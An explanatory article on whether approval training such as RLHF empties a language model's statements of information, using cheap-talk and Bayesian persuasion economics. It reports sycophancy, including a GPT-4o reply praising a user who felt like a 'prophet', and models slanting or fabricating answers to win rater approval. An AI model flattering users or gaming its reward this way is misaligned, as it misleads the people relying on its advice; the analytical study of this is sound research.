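# When Training for Human Approval Makes a Model's Statements Uninformative

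## Approval training seen as communication

Approval training means training a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT in 2022. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success, such as writing a good poem or a tactful letter. Developers also apply it to questions that have a right answer. A rater who doesn't know that answer can only judge how good a response looks, and so may approve of a false one.

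Since the early 1980s, economists have studied situations like this, in which an informed speaker gains from the listener's reaction whether or not the listener ends up with the truth. The listener sometimes still learns a good deal and sometimes learns nothing, however fluent the speaker is. There is disagreement about how far approval must diverge from truth before a language model's statements become that uninformative, and part of it concerns how closely training resembles the situations the economists studied.

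### How approval training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes a basic recipe with three steps. First, the developer takes a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and trains it on sample questions and answers until it replies to a question instead of adding more questions. Second, raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people prefer. Third, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

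The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If A's score is 1 higher, A is chosen about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth. If raters prefer true answers, those answers score higher, but so does anything else raters like. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be wrong, since raters have to pick one even when both are.

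In the final step, the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting behaviour. A small β means strong optimisation pressure, so training pushes the model hard toward high-reward answers and away from that starting behaviour.

A hypothetical case shows how much β matters. Suppose a question has only two candidate answers, one blunt and true, the other flattering and false. Raters prefer the flattering one 60 per cent of the time, and the starting model gives it 10 per cent of the time. The algorithm best meets its objective by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling. With the same raters, the tuned model flatters 14 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 86 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

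Real training in 2026 is more complicated than this. RLHF is one of several stages, and language models often stand in for human raters. Developers also train models on mathematics and code tasks whose results a computer can check, so approval accounts for only part of how a finished model behaves.

People most often blame approval training for sycophancy, which means moving an answer toward what the user believes or wants and away from what the model's evidence supports. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that became notorious for sycophancy. When one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". According to Lambert, preference data that give more weight to being supportive than to being accurate can reinforce such replies.

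A model that agrees with a user is not necessarily sycophantic, because the user's opinion can itself be evidence. Atwell and colleagues (2025) therefore count as sycophancy only the part of a model's shift towards the user's view that exceeds the shift a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts recognised open flattery as sycophantic but split over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. Leaving out an objection can do as much harm as a false compliment to someone trying to learn whether a plan will work.

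### Sender and receiver, rater and user

In the economic theory, a sender who knows the state of the world (the fact at issue) sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Approval training fits this description in two ways, each with a different receiver.

| In the theory | During training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | What is true about the prompt | What is true about the user's question |
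| Sender | The model | The model |
| Receiver | The rater, or a reward model in the rater's place | The user |
| Receiver's action | A choice between answers, or a score | A belief or a decision |
| Sender's payoff | That choice or score | None, unless the developer collects feedback |

Raters' judgements shape the model, but users bear the consequences of its answers. Someone paid to compare two explanations of a drug interaction, for example, will never take the drug. How carefully raters check facts affects the quality of the answers users get, though users never see that work. Most of the preference data behind popular models comes from professional workforces, and Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences expressed in that setting carry over to the people who later use the model.

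Making the user the rater does not obviously help. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users usually press them before learning whether the advice was good. A model can also flatter the user's beliefs and feelings, which a stranger comparing two answers may not share. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the two roles is awkward in practice because a long conversation has to continue from the answer the rater chose, so the person writing the prompts more or less has to be the rater.

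### Strategy without intention

The theory of senders and payoffs can apply to a model that doesn't want anything. It requires only that messages shift toward those with higher payoffs, and training produces this shift by selection. The algorithm samples several answers, the agreeable ones score higher, and training makes agreeable answers more common. None of these steps requires an intent to please. Ye and colleagues likewise treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, since researchers can seldom observe intent.

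Even very simple programs show this mechanism. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study a sender that is little more than a table. For each pair of state and message, the table holds a running estimate of the payoff, and the program favours messages with high estimates. It has no model of the listener. Suppose it begins by sending messages at random, and one message happens to become slightly more common in one state. A listener who knows the sender's current habits will then respond to that message with an action slightly better suited to that state. If sender and listener want the same thing, the payoff and its estimate rise, the sender uses the message more often in that state, and the message comes to indicate that state. Calvano and colleagues call this process "reward-driven adaptation".

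*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) went further and made both sides simple learners, neither with a model of the other. In most of the simulations, each side learned to respond to the other about as well as a player who calculated the best response.

A language model is very different from a payoff table, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge concerns about how far their results extend. Their listener also adapts instantly to every change in the sender's habits, whereas a reward model normally stays fixed through a training run. Their results show that speech can look strategic when no one is planning it, but not how much of this speech approval training produces.

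### What makes a statement informative

A statement is informative if its wording depends on the truth, so that a rational listener who hears it should change their beliefs according to Bayes' rule.

Suppose a user asks a model whether a business plan is sound, and half of all such plans are. The model answers "sound" for 90 per cent of the sound plans and for 60 per cent of the flawed ones. The chance that a plan is sound, given that the model has praised it, is

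(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

Praise should raise the user's confidence that a plan is sound from 50 per cent to 60, while a verdict of "flawed" should lower it to 20. A flatterer's criticism is therefore more informative than its praise. How informative the verdicts are depends on the gap between the model's rates of praise for sound plans (90 per cent) and flawed ones (60 per cent), not on how often it praises plans overall. If it also praised 90 per cent of flawed plans, either verdict would leave the user at 50 per cent. The arithmetic is the same whether the model misjudges flawed plans through flattery or ignorance.

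Mutual information measures this as the average amount by which a message reduces the listener's uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. The user in the example starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the answer "sound", 0.97 bits remain, and after "flawed", 0.72 bits remain. The answer is "sound" three times in four, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.91 bits and the mutual information is about 0.09 bits. A model that always answered correctly would remove the whole bit. Condorelli and Furlan divide mutual information by the starting uncertainty, which gives a scale from 0, where messages are unrelated to the truth, to 1, where they reveal it completely.

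The value of information is how much it improves the listener's decisions. Bits do not measure this value, because it depends on what is at stake. Suppose going ahead with a sound plan earns $10,000 and going ahead with a flawed one loses $10,000. Without advice, the user breaks even on average. The user gains $1,500 on average by going ahead only when the model answers "sound".

If the loss were $2,000 instead, going ahead would be a good bet even after the answer "flawed", so the user would have done the same without asking. If it were $20,000, the user should hold back even after "sound". In both cases the statement still carries 0.09 bits but doesn't help the user. It helps only users whose minimum probability for going ahead is between 20 and 60 per cent.

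A message can also be informative yet worthless to every listener with a certain kind of problem. Calvano and colleagues describe a state equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and a receiver who wants to match it as closely as possible. The sender uses one message for the two extremes, 0 and 1, and another for everything in between. The receiver learns something about the state from either message, but the best guess after either is 0.5, the same as without a message.

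### Equilibrium and babbling

An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for speaking and one for listening, where neither side could do better by changing its habit alone. In a babbling equilibrium, the messages do not depend on the truth, and listeners rightly ignore them. A model that warmly praised every business plan, in polished and specific prose, would still be babbling if the praise never depended on the plan's merits. Economists call it pooling when a speaker sends the same message in different situations. Pooling can be partial, as when an adviser distinguishes disastrous plans from the rest but describes mediocre and excellent ones in the same words.

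Babbling is always an equilibrium when sending a message doesn't itself affect either party's payoff, even if both parties want exactly the same thing. The sender gains nothing by being truthful if the receiver ignores the messages, and the receiver has no reason to listen to messages that carry no information. The existence of a babbling equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that babbling will occur. The important questions are whether a more informative equilibrium exists and whether training leads to it.

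Equilibrium also assumes that listeners know how the speaker decides what to say. If a model praises everything and a user believes the praise, the two are not in equilibrium, and the user can end up worse off than one who never asked.

### Three views and what divides them

One view is that approval training, taken far enough, makes a model's statements uninformative. Once what wins approval differs enough from what is true, the same answers earn the most approval whatever the facts are, so a rational reader should ignore them.

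Others expect approval training to produce slant, a systematic shift of statements in one direction. An adviser who always rates plans two points too high on a ten-point scale is still useful to anyone who knows to subtract two points.

The remaining view is that models of strategic speakers apply only partly to a trained model, because it is a learner. It starts with habits from its earlier training, a penalty keeps it close to those habits, and training may stop long before it reaches anything like an equilibrium.

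Much of the disagreement is about how far approval departs from truth, and whether the gap is constant or varies by rater and topic. Readers would have to know the gap to correct for it.

Which theory applies is also disputed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches concepts from game theory to reinforcement learning, separates cheap talk from persuasion. In cheap talk, sending a message doesn't reduce the speaker's payoff or commit the speaker to anything. In persuasion, one party commits in advance to a policy for releasing information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) classifies what language models say as cheap talk, arguing that they answer after seeing the input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. However, a released model's way of answering stays the same until the next update, and anyone can test it.

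It is also unclear whether learning settles down. When sender and receiver want different things, the paired learners in Condorelli and Furlan's study mostly reach an equilibrium, but the lone learner in Calvano and colleagues' study never does. And if approval training does make a model's statements less informative, we don't yet know which remedy would fix this: a different reward, a way of checking answers, or a record long enough for users to learn when to believe the model.

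## The view that approval-seeking empties statements of information

The case for this view starts with mathematical proofs from economics. Economists have proved that when a speaker wants a different reaction from the one the facts call for, the speaker's statements must become less precise, and that they carry no useful information when the difference is large enough. In these proofs, the speaker knows the truth and the listener reasons perfectly, so the loss is not due to ignorance or gullibility.

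### A speaker with a fixed bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version, a sender learns the state θ, a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which might represent the quality of a business plan. The sender then sends a message that the receiver cannot check and that does not itself affect either party's payoff. After reading it, the receiver chooses an action a, such as a rating of the plan.

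The receiver loses (a − θ)², where a is the rating it gives and θ is the rating the plan deserves, so doubling an error quadruples the loss. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants a rating higher than the plan deserves by a fixed amount b, the bias, which both sides know. Because losses are squared, the receiver's best rating is the average of all the values of θ that could have led to the message.

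Full honesty cannot last here. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the receiver believes every report. A sender who sees 0.40 does better by reporting 0.45. A receiver who expects this can subtract 0.05, but then the sender does better by reporting 0.50. However much the receiver subtracts, the sender does better by exaggerating 0.05 more than that, so the process never settles.

A sender can stay honest if the possible states are far enough apart. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, gives an example with four states (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a sender who wants a rating 3/16 above the true state, a gap called the bias. If the sender sees 0 and reports it, the rating is 3/16 lower than it wants. If it claims 1/4, the rating is only 1/16 too high, so it lies. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest lie would miss the rating it wants by more than the truth does, so it would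 stay honest. For a yes-or-no question, with the answers coded as 0 and 1, the sender stays honest with any bias up to 1/2. The argument that approval-seeking makes statements uninformative is therefore stronger for matters of degree, such as how good a plan is, than for plain facts.

When the state can be any number from 0 to 1, a message can reveal at most which interval the state lies in. Suppose two messages lead to different ratings. The sender prefers whichever rating is closer to θ + b, its ideal rating in state θ. In one state, θ\*, the ideal rating is exactly halfway between the two. The sender prefers the lower rating in every state below θ\* and the higher rating in every state above it, so the states that lead to each rating form an interval.

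The two ratings must also be at least 2b apart. The lower one is an average of states below θ\*, so it is no higher than θ\*. The halfway point between the ratings is θ\* + b, so the lower rating is at least b below it and the higher rating is at least b above it. Only a limited number of ratings with such gaps fit between 0 and 1. However precise or detailed the sender's message is, a rational receiver learns only which interval the state is in.

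### How large a bias leaves nothing

The same reasoning fixes the intervals exactly. Call the cut-points θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_N = 1. A receiver who knows only the interval picks its midpoint. At each cut-point the sender must find the two neighbouring midpoints equally good, so its ideal rating lies halfway between them:

θ_n + b = ½ × [(θ_{n−1} + θ_n)/2 + (θ_n + θ_{n+1})/2]

which rearranges to

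θ_{n+1} − θ_n = (θ_n − θ_{n−1}) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Reports get vaguer towards the top because that is the direction in which the sender wants to push. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N intervals together have length

Nℓ + 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Dean (2017) reaches the same limit in *Cheap Talk* by solving for every cut-point. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so the only equilibrium is babbling when the bias b is 1/4 or more.

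With a bias of 0.05, three intervals fit because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, while four would need 1.2. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the others about 0.33 and 0.53, so the cuts are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The receiver's uncertainty, measured as variance, starts at 1/12. Within an interval of length L it is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the average variance after the message is (0.13³ + 0.33³ + 0.53³)/12. This is about 19 per cent of the original variance, so the messages remove about 81 per cent.

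With a bias of 0.2, there are two intervals, of lengths 0.1 and 0.9. The messages reduce the variance only to (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 73 per cent of the original.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut-points | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

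A bias of 0.2 describes an adviser who wants every plan rated two points too high on a ten-point scale. Such an adviser can credibly convey only whether a plan is in the worst tenth. Subtracting two points from its ratings doesn't recover the rest of its information, because an adviser who expected the subtraction would add more.

The variance removed shrinks smoothly to zero as the bias approaches 1/4. At a bias of 0.24 it is already down to 6 per cent, so a statement can be nearly worthless in practice before it carries no information at all.

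The receiver's ratings are right on average, so the sender doesn't get the inflated ratings it wants, and its expected loss equals the receiver's plus b². The sender would do better if it could commit to honesty, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

These figures describe the most informative equilibrium. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, down to babbling, but Sobel and Crawford argued for the most informative one because both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof that the interval equilibria exist.) Later work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which Wolitzky summarises, supports the same choice with a test that an equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would not want to prove that it is in that state. Babbling fails this test at a bias of 0.2. The receiver rates every plan 0.5, but a sender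 with a worthless plan wants a rating of 0.2, so it would rather prove the plan worthless and get 0, which is closer. Babbling passes only when the bias is at least 1/4. Defenders of the view therefore need a large bias or a different kind of motive.

### A speaker who wants the same reaction whatever the truth

A sender with a fixed bias still wants better plans to get higher ratings, and this shared interest makes its messages credible. With a bias of 0.2, the sender reports that a terrible plan is terrible because the only other available rating, 0.55, is too high even for the sender.

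Without that shared interest, a sender that wants only the highest rating it can get will use whichever messages lead to that rating, whether the plan is good or bad. All the messages it uses therefore lead to the same rating, which must be 0.5, the rating the receiver would have chosen without listening. The messages might still separate extreme plans from middling ones, as in Calvano and colleagues' example, but they can't move the receiver's estimate up or down.

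The sender's praise is uninformative even when the sender and receiver want the same rating. If the plan is perfect, both want a rating of 1, and the praise is true. But the receiver learns nothing about the plan's quality from it, because the sender would have given a worthless plan the same praise.

Most speakers presumably have mixed motives, and the model can say how much approval-seeking is too much. Let the sender lose (a − θ)² for inaccuracy, just as the receiver does, and gain λa from a high rating. Its total payoff is

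−(a − θ)² + λa = −(a − θ − λ/2)² + a term that does not depend on a

So the mixture acts exactly like a fixed bias of λ/2, and messages carry no information once λ reaches 1/2. The worst possible error, a rating of 1 for a plan worth 0, has an accuracy penalty of 1, while raising a rating from 0 to 1 gains the sender λ in approval. At the threshold, then, the approval gained by moving a listener across the whole scale is half the penalty for the worst error. In this sense, a sender can care more about accuracy than about approval and still be unable to say anything credible.

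Approval training comes closest to emptying a model's statements of information on matters that raters cannot check. A reward model computes its score from the prompt and the answer alone. Where the raters knew the facts, they tended to reject false answers, so the score partly reflects the truth. But suppose the language model has information that the raters and the reward model lack. Then the same answer scores highest whatever the truth is, and strong optimisation pushes the model towards that answer. If this is right, approval training removes from the model's statements the knowledge that people would most want to consult it for, and leaves what the raters already knew.

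### Where a speaker of this kind can still inform

The speaker's statements cannot convey information when the question has one dimension and the speaker's payoff always rises with the listener's estimate. If either condition fails, they can convey some.

Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010). A seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The value of each to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller knows both values, while the buyer knows only the value of not buying, which is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the seller says nothing, each good is worth 0.5 on average, and the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, that good is worth 2/3 on average, and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie, because naming the worse good would not make a sale more likely.

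Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that the sender can truthfully reveal some information whenever the state has at least two dimensions, the receiver's action is the average state given the message, and the sender's payoff is continuous and doesn't depend on the state. For example, if the possible states are points in a square, any straight line through the middle divides the square in two, and the sender can announce which side the true point is on. If the sender prefers to announce one side, rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides and so reverses the preference. Because the payoff is continuous, there must be an angle in between at which the sender is indifferent between the two announcements, and with the line at that angle the sender has no reason to lie.

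However, the receiver learns only about things the sender doesn't care about. The buyer learns from the seller's statement how the two goods compare, but nothing about their total value. Similarly, an approval-seeking model could rank two drafts of a letter honestly without giving any clue whether either was fit to send.

Even the adviser's comparison of options becomes less reliable when one looks better from the start. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about the merits of several projects but ignores the value of rejecting them all. When rejection is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards recommending projects that are "conditionally better-looking", even when both would gain from choosing another.

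The second exception can arise even with a yes-or-no question. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) imagine a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only when at least 75 per cent sure that it is the good one. Whichever reform is good, the think tank earns 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and nothing if neither passes. The think tank cannot simply be honest, because if the lawmaker believed its recommendations, it would always recommend reform 2.

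The think tank can, though, make its favourite recommendation less reliable. It recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. On hearing "reform 2", the lawmaker is exactly 75 per cent sure that reform 2 is good, and so is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. The lawmaker passes it half the time, which earns the think tank 1 on average. On hearing "reform 1", the lawmaker is certain and passes it, which also earns the think tank 1. The think tank therefore gains nothing by switching recommendations. Because the lawmaker is indifferent after hearing "reform 2", all of the lawmaker's benefit comes from recommendations of reform 1, which the think tank likes less.

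This works because the think tank's payoff doesn't rise steadily with the lawmaker's confidence in reform 2. The think tank earns something when that confidence is very low, nothing when it is in the middle, and the most when it is high. Lipnowski and Ravid find the same with a broker whose fee grows with the size of a client's trade, whether the client buys or sells. The broker can credibly tell the client to hold more or less than a certain amount, since either message leads to a trade.

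Both exceptions are fragile because the speaker has to be exactly indifferent between its messages and yet let the truth decide which one to send. Wolitzky objects that any slight private preference would determine the message instead. If the seller earned a cent more on one of the goods, and the buyer didn't know which, the seller would recommend that good every time. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative equilibrium of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's kind survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences.

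Steg and colleagues reach a milder result by assuming that the receiver knows the speaker's preferences and that these depend very slightly on the truth. For questions with two possible answers, they show that some informative equilibria survive many, but not all, small changes of this sort. The think tank can still secure its payoff of 1. Whether statements remain informative thus depends greatly on whether listeners know the speaker's minor preferences. Reward models pick up many such preferences, perhaps for a certain length or tone, and few users could list them. In this respect, the exceptions apply less well to language models than to the think tank.

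### Approval for agreeing

The discussion so far has assumed that the listener approves of good news. Raters and users also approve of answers that match what they already think. Economists have studied the motive to tell people what they already think, both in offices and in newspapers.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, looks at firms that reward workers on a supervisor's subjective judgement. The firm wants workers to make an effort to find things out, and a natural way to check is to compare their reports with the supervisor's findings. But that gives workers an incentive to conform. As Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) summarise the mechanism in *Professional Advice*, the worker has one piece of evidence about the facts and another about the supervisor's opinion. If pay depends on how close the report is to that opinion, the worker reports a best guess of it, and the supervisor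 can only partly recover the worker's own evidence.

How much the supervisor can learn from the worker's report depends on how well the worker knows the supervisor's opinion. A worker who has no idea what the supervisor thinks has to guess from the facts, so the report reveals all of the worker's evidence. If the worker knows the opinion exactly, they can just repeat it, and the report reveals none of that evidence. A chatbot is in this second position when a user starts a conversation by telling it what they believe.

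Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, even though they will then put in less effort. But Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a better-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Prendergast's result is therefore a reason to avoid one way of scoring reports, which ordinary approval training resembles when raters mark answers against their own opinions.

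Listeners can reward agreement even if they aren't vain. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that a claim is true, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to know the facts or to be choosing its report by tossing a coin. If the paper reports that the claim is true, the reader should become 62 per cent confident that it knows the facts. If it reports that the claim is false, that confidence should fall to 29 per cent. A paper that wants to look well informed therefore gains by confirming what its readers believe, even when they reason correctly.

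Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, build a theory of the press on this inference. In their theory, newspapers slant coverage even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers. The slant should be weaker where readers get independent evidence of what happened, and the paper presents empirical evidence consistent with that. By the same logic, a model's agreement should be least informative on questions users have no other way to answer, which are also the ones where they most need an answer.

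### Approval for seeming well informed

Seeking approval can prevent completely truthful reporting even when the evaluator later checks the report against the facts. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who wants only to look able. An evaluator hears the expert's report, later sees the truth and judges the expert's ability by comparing the two. They prove that when evidence can take any value on a continuous scale, completely truthful reporting is impossible except in special cases.

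Their simplest example has a yes-or-no question and an expert who doesn't know their own ability. If the expert's evidence points the right way 75 per cent of the time on average, the expert can report it honestly when the evaluator's initial confidence in "yes" is between 25 and 75 per cent. Outside that range, the expert's answer conveys no information. At 80 per cent, for instance, an expert with evidence for "no" still thinks "yes" is more likely, at 57 per cent. The expert therefore says "yes" whatever the evidence is, because that answer has the better chance of turning out right.

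The expert's "yes" is an honest best guess, but it omits a warning. An honest account of the evidence would have cut the evaluator's confidence from 80 per cent to 57, which could have helped someone deciding whether to risk money or health.

When evidence varies in strength, an expert can sometimes convey much less. The model in Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2002 paper allows at most two messages, so the expert can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. On a yes-or-no question, an expert of middling reputation can do even this only if the evaluator starts between about 49.3 and 50.7 per cent confident that the answer is yes. If the evaluator starts below one third or above two thirds, no expert can say anything credible, however good their reputation. These thresholds are specific to this model, and other assumptions about the evidence allow experts to convey more. The same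 paper shows that if the evaluator never learns the truth, the expert can convey nothing unless the evaluator's initial beliefs are perfectly balanced. A rater who compares two answers for a few minutes and moves on to the next pair is in much the same position as this evaluator.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts who want to look competent may exaggerate rather than agree with the evaluator if they know how able they are. An able expert trusts the evidence more, so their estimate is further from what everyone expected than a weak expert's. An evaluator who takes estimates at face value will therefore see a bold one as a sign of ability, which gives every expert a reason to sound bolder than the evidence warrants. In their examples with such experts, some information always gets through, because the ablest can risk contradicting what the evaluator believes. This counts against the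 simplest form of the view that approval-seeking empties statements of information. If a model has some internal sense of when it is right and its raters admire confidence, its statements might be exaggerated but still informative.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) applies this theory to chatbots. In its model, a human judge sees two answers to the same query, one from a system with access to the facts and one from a system without it. Each system gains only if the judge picks it as the informed one. In several versions of the model, the uninformed system shifts its made-up answers towards what the judge already finds plausible. The informed system can stay truthful, but only because it has a rival and because of how the judge chooses when both answers look plausible.

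### What the argument assumes about the listener

All these results assume that the receiver knows a great deal. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias, knows which message the sender would choose in every state, and applies Bayes' rule without error. The receiver has no other source of information and cannot promise in advance to respond in a particular way. A receiver who could make such a promise could learn more from the sender.

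People only partly fit this description. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had volunteers play the reputation game in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the facts were more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to be truthful. But the experimenters also saw behaviour that the standard theory does not predict.

For a fixed bias, the argument depends on the receiver discounting the sender's reports. This discounting drives the sender to inflate further, until only broad intervals remain credible. If the receiver instead believes every number, a sender with a bias of 0.05 reports 0.45 for 0.40 and 0.75 for 0.70, and has no reason to inflate further because it already gets the ratings it wants. Its reports mislead the receiver, but they still follow the truth closely except near the top of the scale, where the sender can't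 add the full 0.05. A reward model that stays fixed through a training run is more like this believing receiver than the one in the theory, since it doesn't learn to discount.

A speaker that wants the highest rating in every state reports 1 for every plan, even when its audience believes every number.

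## The view that trained statements are slanted but not empty

Crawford and Sobel's sender decides what to say in each case after seeing the truth, and it can exaggerate whenever that serves its interests. People who expect trained models to be slanted but informative think a released language model is closer to a sender that must choose a rule for speaking in advance and keep to it. If listeners know the rule, they can work out how much each message reveals about the truth.

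### Fixed weights as a commitment

A developer fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, before users ask it anything. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists "frozen weights" as machine learning's counterpart to a credible commitment. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) build a theory on the same idea. In their theory, each AI company commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, and the user, who knows all the rules, decides how best to use the models.

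If a model's habits are fixed, its statements can be informative even to users who don't trust it. Users who know how often a flattering model praises flawed plans can still treat its praise as weak evidence, whatever the training rewarded. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard model of a sender that commits in advance to a rule for what it reports. They note that commitment rules out babbling equilibria, in which messages carry no information. Their real-world examples include a school that grades students on a deliberately coarse scale and an agency that scores hospitals by a set procedure.

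Committing to a reporting rule can make a speaker completely honest, even if nothing it said would be credible otherwise. Crawford and Sobel's adviser, which has a fixed bias b, expects to lose b² more than a rational receiver does, whatever rule it follows. Its best rule is therefore the one that makes the receiver's ratings most accurate, which is to report every plan's exact quality. This holds even at a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing. Applying this result to training assumes that training finds the rule a far-sighted sender would choose, which is doubtful for a method that rewards one answer at a time.

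### The prosecutor and the judge

Other motives lead to less honesty. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe the chance of guilt is 30 per cent. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to run. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result.

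An investigation that always found the truth would produce convictions 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with one that implicates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report of "guilty" | Report of "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that only about 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

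The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone, which is the correct verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants. With it, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so the total is still 70. The 30 wrong verdicts are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

The reports are still informative. A report of "innocent" lowers the judge's estimate of the chance of guilt from 30 per cent to zero, and a report of "guilty" raises it to 50 per cent. On average, the reports remove 0.28 of the judge's 0.88 bits of uncertainty, about three times as much as the flattering verdicts on business plans did.

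The prosecutor implicates innocent people until a "guilty" report leaves the judge only 50 per cent sure, because the judge will still convict everyone implicated. The investigation never clears a guilty defendant, because that would lose a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that if the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that it is the right one. A model that sought approval in this way would be completely reliable when it criticised a plan.

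A judge willing to convict at a 40 per cent chance of guilt would benefit from the same reports. The prosecutor kept all the benefit by designing the reports for one judge's exact standard. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver with private information need not end up indifferent. A released model answers many people whose standards it mostly doesn't know, so its slanted advice probably leaves some of them better off.

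Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that if the prosecutor could choose what to say after seeing the result, the judge would ignore the reports and always acquit.

### When a committed sender tells everything, something or nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow find any sender's best rule by graphing the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 until the judge is 50 per cent sure of guilt, then jumps to 1. Bayes' rule requires only that the beliefs the sender produces average out to the receiver's starting belief. A 30 per cent chance of guilt can become 0 per cent in four cases out of ten and 50 per cent in the other six, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

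The average payoff from splitting a belief in two is the height, at the starting belief, of the straight line between the two resulting points on the graph. The sender wants the split whose line is highest there. For the prosecutor, that line runs from 0 at no chance of guilt to 1 at a 50 per cent chance, and its height at 30 per cent is 0.6, the share of defendants convicted. Economists call the method concavification, because the best payoffs for all starting beliefs form the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph.

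If the graph curves upwards throughout, each increase in belief is worth more to the sender than the last, so the sender always gains by spreading beliefs out and reveals everything. If it curves downwards throughout, the sender reveals nothing. Graphs with steps often lead to partial disclosure, but this also depends on the starting belief. If the judge began 60 per cent sure of guilt, the prosecutor would already have the conviction and would do best not to investigate.

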